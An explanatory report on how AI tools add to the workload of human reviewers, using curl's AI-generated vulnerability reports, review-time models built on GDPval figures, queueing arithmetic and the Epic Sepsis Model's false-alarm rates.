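# When AI assistance increases the workload of the humans who oversee it

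## Background: human oversight and the cost of checking

On 5 November 2026, an AI scanning service run by the company Anthropic emailed 45 reports of supposed security vulnerabilities to the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program built into phones, cars and televisions. The maintainers, who decide which changes to the program to accept, spent the following days assessing the reports one by one. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by curl's founder Daniel Stenberg, five reports described real vulnerabilities, 36 described ordinary bugs, three described problems that did not exist, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

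The search was faster than the sorting. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's account of using one of its models to find flaws in widely used software, shows the same imbalance on a larger scale. By May 2026 Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, and it counted 75 as patched. Many of the reports were recent, which explains part of the gap, but some maintainers had also asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

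AI tools are often promoted as saving time for people who check, approve or decide. This report calls these people reviewers, whatever their field. Examples include a doctor reading a warning, a moderator looking at a post and a maintainer looking at a patch. A tool's verification burden is the total human time, across everyone involved, spent checking its output and dealing with what the checks find. Stenberg explains in *The pressure* (2026) that when a report to curl is correct, someone still has to judge how serious the flaw is, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory and correspond with whoever sent the report. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Garousi, 2026) describes a similar concept for software, "oversight burden", which also includes the work of fitting AI-written code into an existing system. Garousi based it on eight sources, seven of them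 blog posts or similar material, so it is more useful as a concept than as a measurement.

The time spent checking AI output is separate from the time of the person using the tool. A programmer who asks an AI agent for a patch may save an afternoon. The patch then goes to the project as a pull request, a proposed change that someone must review before it is merged, and the reviewer saves no time. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners about such pull requests. Respondents objected to code that came without a rationale, evidence of testing or anyone who would answer for it later, because the reviewer then had to supply what was missing. They did not reject AI-written code as such. These are self-reports rather than measured times, but they show how the user's time can fall while the reviewer's rises.

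Sometimes the person who uses an AI system also reviews its output, so the time saved and the time spent checking are part of the same working day. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a system that drafts nurses' shift-handover notes in three Taiwanese hospitals. The nurses had to inspect, correct and confirm each draft, but documentation still took them less time than before.

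### How an aid adds work

An AI tool can add to the verification burden by raising false alarms, producing drafts that someone must check, increasing the number of items to review, or needing upkeep. One tool can do several of these at once.

False alarms come from tools that produce alerts or flags, which are messages that an item may need human attention. The share of flagged items that really have the problem is the tool's precision (medicine calls it positive predictive value). In the curl email, 5 of the 45 reports were vulnerabilities, a precision of 11%. But 41 of the 45 identified something worth fixing, so if the maintainers had asked for bugs of any kind, the precision would have been 91%. Most of the tool's false alarms were real defects wrongly labelled as vulnerabilities. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that have the problem. When the problem is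 rare, even a detector that seldom errs on a single item can produce mostly false flags. People who see many false or irrelevant warnings tend to start dismissing warnings in general, including some true ones, which is known as alert fatigue.

Drafts take time to read even when they are right. Some of the patches that came with the curl reports were almost exactly what the code needed, but more commonly a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix by hand. Checking time also depends on the length of the draft. Garousi contrasts tools that complete a line or two of code, which a programmer accepts or discards at a glance, with chat tools that produce whole classes and test suites. A reviewer can save time by reading less closely. Over-trust is the belief that an AI errs less often than it does, and a reviewer who holds it will check too little and let through escaped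 errors, the ones that pass review and reach whoever uses the result. A short checking time may therefore mean that the drafts are good or that reviewers are barely reading them.

Induced volume is the extra material that people send for review because AI made it easier to produce or submit. Curl is a clear example because the volume grew while the quality improved. In 2025 and early 2026, the project received so many worthless AI-written reports that it stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the worthless reports had stopped, and the share of reports that proved to be vulnerabilities had returned to its earlier level of around 15 or 16%. Yet in May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. If the share of genuine reports stayed the same, the maintainers had several times as many flaws to patch and announce, so better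 AI had increased their work. Stenberg considers this good for curl, since every valid report leads to a repair, but it was more work than the team could handle. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, and Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, recounts that they used part of the time to review a backlog of pull requests.

Scientists who adopted large language models also raised their output, by between 23.7% and 89.3% depending on their field and background, according to figures that *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites. The figures cover more than two million preprints, which are papers that researchers post before peer review.

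Upkeep is the least visible of the four, because much of it falls on technical staff whom nobody thinks of as reviewers. At the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals, an algorithm prompts cancer doctors to talk with patients about end-of-life preferences. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* reports that during the covid-19 pandemic it became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die, and that staff learned of this only through a routine check. By then it had failed hundreds of times to prompt the conversation. Checking for such problems in advance is slow. At Stanford, an audit of just two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of staff time over eight to ten months.

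Wang and Wang describe a similar case in their review of hospital systems. At UW Health, an American hospital group, the accuracy of diagnosis coding in AI-drafted notes fell from 79% to 35%, a drop linked to a template change. Staff who monitored the tool caught the problem, redesigned the template and retrained users. We shouldn't expect a drop that large elsewhere, but it is common for staff to have to monitor a tool and then find time to fix its problems.

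### Why a person stays in the process

The law often forbids the quickest way to eliminate checking, which is to remove the human checker. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems and be able to detect and address anomalies. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that such rules assume reviewers can keep scrutinising output however much there is, and argues that review becomes nominal once the volume persistently exceeds their capacity. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that AI agents already act too fast and too often for the person legally responsible for them to keep control. People also check because they feel responsible for the result. A software practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reads AI results line by line and explained, "I'm accountable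 for it".

The tools are also unreliable. One of the 45 reports to the curl maintainers recommended replacing correct code with vulnerable code, in the same format as the other 44. A project that applied every suggested patch automatically would have introduced that vulnerability and had no way of knowing which patch was responsible.

The last reason would apply even if the tool made no mistakes. The curl project has been raising its threshold for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, and now files the more far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs. Some of the maintainers' disagreement with the scanner's findings is therefore about how much a remote danger should matter, which is for the project to decide. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the general point with a model of human effort in AI-assisted work, in which perfect automatic checking reduces the effort of verifying and correcting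 but not the effort of saying what one wants.

A person assigned to oversee an automated system may not be able to do the job. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of this problem, based on industrial control rooms and flight decks. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and it tends to be needed when something unusual has gone wrong. Watching is hardly easier, since experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm breaks. The worst problem is that designers often install the computer because it weighs more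 factors, more quickly, than a person can. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer an impossible task, because the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

The vigilance result concerns people waiting for something rare, so it does not apply to every reviewer of AI output. A curl maintainer who receives more than one report a day, for example, complains that reports come too often. The argument about checking a machine that outperforms its checker applies much better to reviewers of AI output.

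### Scalable oversight

Researchers who train AI systems ran into the same shortage, because training often relies on people to judge a system's outputs, and people can judge only so many. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists "scalable supervision" as a research problem, describing it as the case where an objective is too expensive to evaluate frequently. It is now usually called scalable oversight, which means methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks too long or too hard for them to judge unaided, usually with help from other AI (one model might criticise another's answer, for example). Some definitions stress limited resources. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines scalable oversight as effective supervision with limited resources and bandwidth. Others stress difficulty.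 *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. On either definition human time is the scarce input, since a developer can buy more computing power for the AI helper far more easily than more hours of careful human judgement.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human overseers long before AI produces work that experts cannot follow. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. A team could fall behind on reviewing that much code even if every line were easy to understand. One response is selective review, in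 which humans check only some AI outputs, chosen by confidence, risk or random sampling. This saves the time needed to check the other outputs but lets through any errors they contain.

### Three meanings of "more work"

Someone who complains that AI has added work may mean that each item takes longer, that the total has grown, or that the work has moved to someone else. Suppose a maintainer reviews ten pull requests a week at 30 minutes each, or 300 minutes in all. Some months after contributors start using AI, the weekly total is 400 minutes. Each pull request may now take 40 minutes. Or each may take only 20 minutes, because the tests are better and the descriptions clearer, but twenty arrive instead of ten. Or contributors who used to spend ten minutes testing each change before submitting it may have stopped, so the maintainer does the testing. In that last case, the total human time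 per change is the same as before. The maintainer's workload is the same in all three cases, but each would need a different remedy.

Bainbridge cites an early case in which computer help made each item take longer. In a 1980 study by Ephrath, a system performed worse with the help because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. The Taiwanese nurses, by contrast, spent less time per item. Curl's security reports show that the total work can rise whether or not each report takes longer. Work can also move to other people. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) gives the example of peer review, where any checking of AI-assisted analysis that authors leave undone passes to the referees, who cannot realistically reconstruct every analysis.

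Who has to check AI output can matter as much as how much checking it needs. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-made course materials at a university, treats these separately. The variability of the output determines how much checking is needed, and a separate arrangement determines who must do it. When that arrangement leaves checking to the students, the burden is heaviest for the weaker ones, who know less of the subject and so have less to check the materials against.

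## How to calculate total checking time

A team's total checking time is the number of items it checks multiplied by the average time per item. Suppose a team reviews 100 items a month at 30 minutes each, for a total of 50 hours. An AI tool then cuts each review to 18 minutes, but AI also makes items easier to produce, so people submit 200 a month. The team now spends 60 hours a month on reviews, ten more than before, even though each review takes 40% less time.

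The team would have saved time if volume had grown by less than two thirds, because at 18 minutes an item, 50 hours is enough for about 167 items. Some increases are much larger. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and *Flow-by-Flow* cites trade-press reports linking the surge to AI-assisted drafting. To handle that month's applications in the usual number of hours, examiners would have to finish each one in about 37% of the usual time.

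Cuts that large are hard to achieve because AI shortens only some parts of a review. *Flow-by-Flow* divides the time per item into classifying the statement, judging it, and responding to it, for example by writing a reasoned rejection or a patch. More accurate AI mainly shortens the judging. If a 30-minute review takes 5 minutes of classifying, 15 of judging and 10 of responding, halving the judging time saves only a quarter of the total. The time spent responding can even grow, since each valid item needs a response, as the curl maintainers found.

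*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a press report that AI agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 pull requests a week, which people still review. At 20 minutes each, 1,300 reviews would take 433 hours a week, or full-time work for about eleven people. If the reviewers had only 300 hours, their coverage ratio, which is the available time divided by the required time, would be 69%. When the ratio falls below 100%, reviewers must either skip some items or check them less thoroughly. In this example, they could still approve all 1,300 by spending under 14 minutes on each, so the number of finished reviews is a poor measure of whether they had enough time.

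### Why rare problems produce mostly false alarms

Often a tool filters the items that reach the reviewer, so checking time depends on the tool's precision. Precision can be calculated from the base rate, the tool's sensitivity (the share of real problems it flags), and its false-positive rate (the share of sound items it flags).

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

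If 1% of 10,000 items have the problem, a tool with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of the 100 bad items. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. The reviewer gets 585 flags, of which 90 are right, a precision of 15%. Precision is low because there are 99 times as many sound items as bad ones, so even a 5% false-positive rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

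The same tool is far more precise when the problem is common. At a base rate of 10%, its precision is 67%. At 0.1%, its precision is under 2%, and the reviewer opens more than 50 flags for each real problem. Most of the tool's flags are false when the base rate is below about 5.3%. If a vendor measures precision on a test set where half the items are bad, the result is therefore a poor guide to the tool's precision in a hospital ward or codebase where one item in a thousand is bad.

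When the problem is rare, greater sensitivity raises precision only slightly. If the tool caught all 100 bad items, precision would rise from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to 48%. Designers can usually lower the false-positive rate by setting the tool to flag fewer items, but then it misses more real problems.

In the 1% example, if each flag takes ten minutes to check, the reviewer spends 97.5 hours, 82.5 of them on false alarms. Whether this saves time depends on what people did before. If they used to read all 10,000 items at ten minutes each, the tool cuts checking time from 1,667 hours to 97.5 but misses ten problems. If nobody checked the items before, it adds 97.5 hours of work. A tool with poor precision can therefore be worth having in the first case and still cause complaints in the second.

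People who submit reports can flood a queue just as a detector can. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites figures showing that the valid share of curl's security reports fell to roughly 5% in 2025, when about 20% of submissions were AI-generated. At 5%, the maintainers had to read 20 reports to find one real vulnerability, compared with six or seven at the project's usual 15 or 16%. The AI-generated reports can't explain the whole drop, because if all of them were worthless and the rest were as good as before, the valid share would still have been about 12%. Either the maintainers failed to recognise many AI-written reports, or the human-written ones got worse too.

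### The review ceiling

When a person must review everything the AI produces, review time limits how much faster the work can get, even if the AI takes no time and makes no mistakes. For example, a task that takes four hours by hand and one hour to review can be done at most four times as fast with AI.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, provides real figures for this calculation. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, and other experts compared unlabelled results from AI models and people. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the task and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, roughly 90 times as fast as the expert, excluding the time needed to check its work.

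The researchers then calculated the expected time when an expert asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the task by hand if the draft is worse than the expert's own work. GPT-5's drafts were at least as good as the expert's work 39% of the time. Generating a draft takes 4.5 minutes and reviewing it takes 109, with a 61% chance of another 404 minutes to do the task by hand. The expected total is about 360 minutes, a speedup of 1.12 times over working by hand from the start. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the speedup is 1.39 times.

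The expert loses time with a weaker model. GPT-4o's drafts passed only 12.5% of the time, so one attempt gave a speedup of 0.87. Repeated attempts gave 0.46, meaning the expert took more than twice as long as without AI. Generating and reviewing a draft takes 113.5 minutes, which is 28% of the 404 minutes the expert needs without AI, so the model saves time only if more than 28% of its drafts are acceptable.

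Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that these speedups depend heavily on assuming that an expert redoes a rejected draft from scratch. If every rejected draft needed only a trivial fix, the time would be 113.5 minutes and the speedup 3.56 times. The true speedup for GPT-5 in this workflow lies between 1.12 and 3.56 times, and is probably not at the bottom of that range. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the drafts that lost, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human version. If the expert redid only that 29% and used the rest as they were, the speedup would be about 2.2 times.

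The review time is also only a rough proxy, because it measures how long graders took on a task they had not graded before. Someone who commissioned the work might be quicker. The calculation leaves out review of the human's own work, which many workplaces require. If a supervisor also spent 109 minutes reviewing that work, the unaided task would take 513 minutes and the ceiling would rise to 4.5.

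Newer models have much higher scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking beat or tied the expert in 70.9% of comparisons, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. Neither announcement included a new review time, so the table below repeats the one-attempt calculation with the original 109 minutes. It counts only human time because the expert can do something else while the model runs.

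| Model | Drafts accepted | Human minutes per task | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 463 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 355 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 227 | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 170 | 2.38 |
| A perfect model | 100% | 109 | 3.71 |

These figures count a tie as a success, which seems fair if the expert's own work is the standard. But this choice affects the speedup a good deal. GPT-5.2 Thinking clearly won only 49.8% of comparisons, and if the expert accepted only those drafts, the speedup would be 1.30.

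The series stops there. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports scores only from a variant of the test that rates models on a relative scale, and the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* omits GDPval. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee, so we can't assume that review has since become unnecessary.

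As drafts improve, review takes up a larger share of the remaining time. For GPT-5.5, review accounts for 109 of the 170 minutes. Halving the review time would raise the speedup from 2.4 to 3.5, almost as much as eliminating every failed draft would.

### How long a reviewer should check

GDPval's calculation gives every model the same review time. In practice people check a reliable tool less, and they are often right to. Lijo adapts a model from the theory of search, developed in the 1940s, to work out how much less. The model uses four quantities:

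- q is the chance that a draft contains a defect.
- k is the average number of minutes it takes to find a defect that is there.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair a defect once the reviewer has found it.
- c is the number of minutes that an escaped defect costs later, to whoever has to deal with it.

The chance of finding a defect within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/k). With k = 5, a checker finds 63% of defects in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen, so each extra minute of checking finds fewer defects than the one before.

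The reviewer wants to minimise the total of checking, repairs and later costs. An extra minute of checking costs one minute. Its benefit is the chance that it turns up a defect, multiplied by c − R, the minutes saved by repairing the defect now. During the first minute that chance is roughly q/k, so starting to check is worthwhile only if q × (c − R)/k is more than 1. This gives a threshold error rate, and above it a best checking time:

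threshold = k / (c − R)

checking time = k × ln(q / threshold)

ln is the natural logarithm. Lijo's example has k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so a defect takes ten minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and ten hours to sort out if the reviewer misses it. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table shows what a reviewer who follows the rule would do as the AI improves.

| Drafts with a defect | Minutes of checking per draft | Defects found per 1,000 drafts | Defects escaping per 1,000 drafts |
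|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 191.5 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 91.5 | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The AI in the fourth row is twenty times as reliable as the AI in the first, but the same number of defects gets through. This is because the reviewer stops when another minute of checking is no longer worthwhile, which depends only on how likely it is that an undetected defect remains. Someone checking poor drafts starts out more suspicious and takes longer to reach that point, but stops at the same level of remaining risk. A better AI therefore saves the reviewer time without reducing the number of defects that escape. That number falls only once the error rate drops below the threshold and the reviewer stops checking altogether.

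The rate of escaped defects per draft is constant, so the total grows with the number of drafts. If better AI leads people to send 2,000 drafts for review instead of 1,000, the number of escaped defects rises from 8.5 to 17, even though every reviewer has behaved sensibly.

Making drafts easier to check can save time and also reduce the number of defects that escape. Suppose 10% of drafts have a defect and better links to the sources halve k to 2.5 minutes. The best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and the escape rate also halves, to 0.42%. An AI with a tenth of the errors would save more time, 11.5 minutes a draft, but as many defects would escape as before. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly advises that software reviewers should be able to challenge a claim of correctness with little effort.

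In this model, over-trust also adds to the total time. Suppose 10% of drafts have a defect but the reviewer believes that only 1% do. The reviewer then checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and ten times as many defects escape. Each draft appears to take about 12 minutes less, counting the repairs that no longer happen, but the total is 33.5 minutes more once somebody has dealt with the extra defects. Believing that the AI errs ten times as often as it does wastes only about 7 minutes a draft, so with these figures it is much better to be too suspicious than too trusting.

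#### Where the model fails

The calculation assumes that a draft has at most one defect that matters, that repairs always work and that the reviewer never raises a false alarm. It also assumes that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check, rather than stopping at the first defect. If the reviewer stops at the first defect, the escape rate is no longer quite constant. Lijo finds that it is 0.60% when 30% of drafts have a defect and 0.84% when 2% do, so a better AI lets slightly more defects through.

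The exponential formula assumes that the reviewer never knows that everything has been covered. This suits a long contract or a large patch, but not a page with nine figures, where a reviewer can look up all nine and be finished, as some of the AI reviewers in Lijo's experiment did. With other search patterns, the checking time no longer follows the logarithm, and the escape rate changes as the AI improves. However the search works, over-trust never leads to more checking or fewer escaped defects.

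The assumption I would expect to fail most often in workplaces concerns c.

The reviewer in the model counts all ten hours lost to an escaped defect, although most of that time is usually someone else's. If the reviewer counts only one of those hours, the threshold rises from 0.85% to 10%, and drafts with a defect rate of 10% are no longer worth checking. The reviewer must also know q, and finding it requires auditing many drafts. Nobody has yet tested with human reviewers whether escaped defects stay level as the AI improves.

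### The break-even cost of an escaped error

An AI tool often saves time and lets through more errors, and then the question is how much an error costs. Lijo suggests reporting the cost at which the saving disappears:

break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task / extra escaped defects per task

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it is worth using as long as sorting out a defect takes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours. This calculation requires measurements of time and errors with and without the tool, but no theory of how people check.

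Lijo applies this calculation to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. Measured by time alone, AI saved 11.5 minutes, or 30%, but it also led to 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred. AI therefore saves no time overall if each extra wrong answer loses about 47 minutes or more. A wrong answer to a client would usually lose more than that.

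### Waiting time

Total checking time also affects how long items wait. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and items arriving at random, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

A reviewer who can handle 10 items a day and receives 8 takes half a day on average to return each one. If arrivals rise to 9.5 a day, the average rises to two days, so a 19% increase in workload quadruples the delay. At 9.9 arrivals a day, the average is ten days. The delay grows this quickly because a reviewer with little slack cannot catch up after one busy morning before the next.

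A tool can speed up each review and still make items take longer to come back. Suppose a reviewer works an eight-hour day and AI help cuts each review from 48 minutes to 40, raising capacity from 10 items a day to 12. If arrivals also rise, from 8 a day to 11.5, the average item takes two days to come back, up from half a day. False alarms can cause the same delay even without a rise in genuine items. At the original capacity of 10 a day, adding 1.5 false flags to 8 genuine items a day also raises the average to two days, if a false flag takes as long to review as a genuine item.

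The formula assumes that arrivals are independent and that review times vary widely. Items that arrive in batches, like the 45 curl reports in one email, wait longer than it predicts, and items wait less when review times are very uniform. The formula also applies only while arrivals stay below capacity. At 11 arrivals a day and a capacity of 10, the backlog grows by one item every day, so there is no stable average.

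Hiring can clear such a backlog, but the relief is temporary if the workload keeps compounding. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed review capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% would nearly double the time remaining. The result assumes that the growth continues and that capacity compounds more slowly than the workload. Capacity might keep up if AI tools kept making reviewers faster.

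### What a study must measure

To show a net saving, researchers need to time the work both with and without AI, from the moment someone receives the task until the result is ready for use. This time must include prompting, checking, repairs and any review by a second person. Ideally, researchers assign tasks to the two conditions at random. Asking people how much time they saved is a poor substitute. Lijo notes that developers in a trial by the research organisation METR misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points.

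Studies also need an independent audit of the finished work, done with and without AI, by people who don't know which items involved AI. People make mistakes without AI too, so the number of errors in AI-assisted work means little without a comparison. An imperfect audit is still useful if it misses the same share of errors in both conditions, because it will understate the difference between them but cannot create one. GDPval has no such audit of the work after review, so its speedups don't show how many errors an expert would have let through.

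Workload depends on total time, and averaging the percentage changes for each task can give the opposite result. If AI lengthens a 10-minute task to 15 minutes and shortens a 200-minute task to 150, the average change is a 12.5% increase, but total time falls by 21%, from 210 minutes to 165.

Even a careful trial of this kind will miss induced volume if it gives each participant a fixed set of tasks. It could correctly show that reviews take 18 minutes instead of 30, even though the team's total monthly review time has risen from 50 hours to 60. To detect the increase, researchers would have to count the items arriving over several months in teams with the tool and in similar teams without it.

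## Clinical alerts and the cost of false alarms

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, develops in only a few per cent of hospital patients, but early treatment saves lives. Hospitals therefore have good reason to set a warning system to flag even doubtful cases, and because so few patients develop sepsis, most of the flags will be false. The Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems builds into its electronic health record software, is an example of how much work this can create for doctors and nurses.

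### From score to override

The current version of the sepsis prediction model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, based on data such as age, diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) explains that each health system picks a threshold, and when a patient's score rises above it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treating for sepsis. The clinician looks at the alert, and perhaps at the patient, and then either acts on the alert or overrides it, which means dismissing it without doing what it recommends.

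The alert threshold largely determines how much work the alerts create for clinicians. Epic acknowledged that a more sensitive setting also picks up patients who are getting worse for reasons other than sepsis, in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Some alerts interrupt the clinician with a pop-up, while others appear as an icon in the record, which the clinician may not notice. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians responded far more often to the pop-ups. Postponing a pop-up saved them no time over completing it, partly because it came back later. Designers who want a response therefore have a reason to choose pop-ups, even though they disrupt more work.

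Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some failed to notice alerts. Many recognised a pop-up by its title or colours and closed it unread, which one doctor compared to whack-a-mole. Others read the alert but struggled to work out what they were supposed to do. The doctors mostly associated unread alerts with risks to patients, and hard-to-interpret alerts with frustration and lost time. Alert fatigue can therefore make an alert system look less time-consuming, since a doctor who has stopped reading alerts spends only a second or two on each one.

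Reading all the test result notifications can take a large part of a doctor's day. In a focus group for *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, one primary care doctor gave a rough estimate of two to three minutes per notification and 60 to 70 notifications a day, which comes to between two and three and a half hours.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

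In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model's first version on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, of which the model caught 843 and missed 1,709. It flagged 6,971 stays in total, so 12% of its flags were correct, and staff would have had to look at about eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis.

Epic's sepsis model caught 843 patients with sepsis, but about 660 of them received antibiotics in time anyway. An alert might have made a difference for the other 183, and the model flagged 38 patients for each of them. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still got timely antibiotics, which leaves roughly 680 who got neither an alert nor prompt treatment. The model therefore identified only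 about a fifth of the patients who most needed an alert.

Epic reasonably replied that the model would likely have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. If staff spent ten minutes checking each alerted patient, finding one such patient would take a little over six hours of staff time, and many hospitals would accept that to treat sepsis sooner. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour of delay with a 4% increase in mortality. But this assumes that staff properly check all 38 patients, including the 37 for whom the alert is false or redundant.

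Some alerts also come too late to help. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer et al., 2024) tested the model's first version in two county emergency departments in Texas and found a median warning time of zero minutes.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it. The table shows the results with each site's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

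| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Precision per encounter | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

The new version of the sepsis model is clearly better. On the same encounters and at the same sensitivity, the old one had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7 to 14%, so the upgrade roughly halved the number of flagged patients per true case. Even with the new version, at least 74% of flagged patients at every site did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital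 that copied another's setting could get a very different number of alerts.

The figures in the last column are much worse than the precision suggests because they count alerts instead of patients. A patient whose score stays high crosses the threshold again every 15 minutes, and most of those crossings are not followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues found the same gap when they ran the second version silently, without retraining, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. There were six false alerts for each true one when counted by patient, and 24 when counted by prediction.

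The obvious remedy is to mute further alerts about a patient for a set time after each one. Wong and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour interval, which substantially reduced the number of alerts, although precision stayed low. Tuttle and colleagues tried the same interval and found that the model's AUROC, measured prediction by prediction, fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silence the alerts that would have come at the right time. The drop may overstate the harm, because muting hides an alert only when staff have already had one about that patient in the past eight hours, and a nurse who acted on the first may not need the second.

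Alerts with low precision can still improve care. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports a study by Tarabichi and colleagues in which patients got antibiotics sooner when staff had the model's warnings. The warnings also went to pharmacists, who appreciated them most. Wong and colleagues, by contrast, did not design their study to measure outcomes such as mortality. They note that in August 2025, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version while more than 100 organisations still used the first, so the older model was still producing false alarms.

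### What an override rate measures

Doctors dismiss most of the warnings they see when prescribing drugs. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%. A 96% rate could mean that nearly all the warnings were useless, or that doctors had stopped reading them. To find out which, researchers ask pharmacists or doctors to review patients' charts and judge whether each override was reasonable.

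The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% across the studies, and it varied greatly with the type of warning. For drug allergies, it was at least 83% in every study that reported a figure. For interactions between two drugs, it was 0% in one study and 84% in another. A hospital that knows only its overall override rate therefore can't tell whether its doctors are dismissing irrelevant warnings or ignoring important ones.

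Alerts sometimes go to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt meant for hospital staff, asking them to verify a patient's home medications. It also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record, and the doctor was right to dismiss it.

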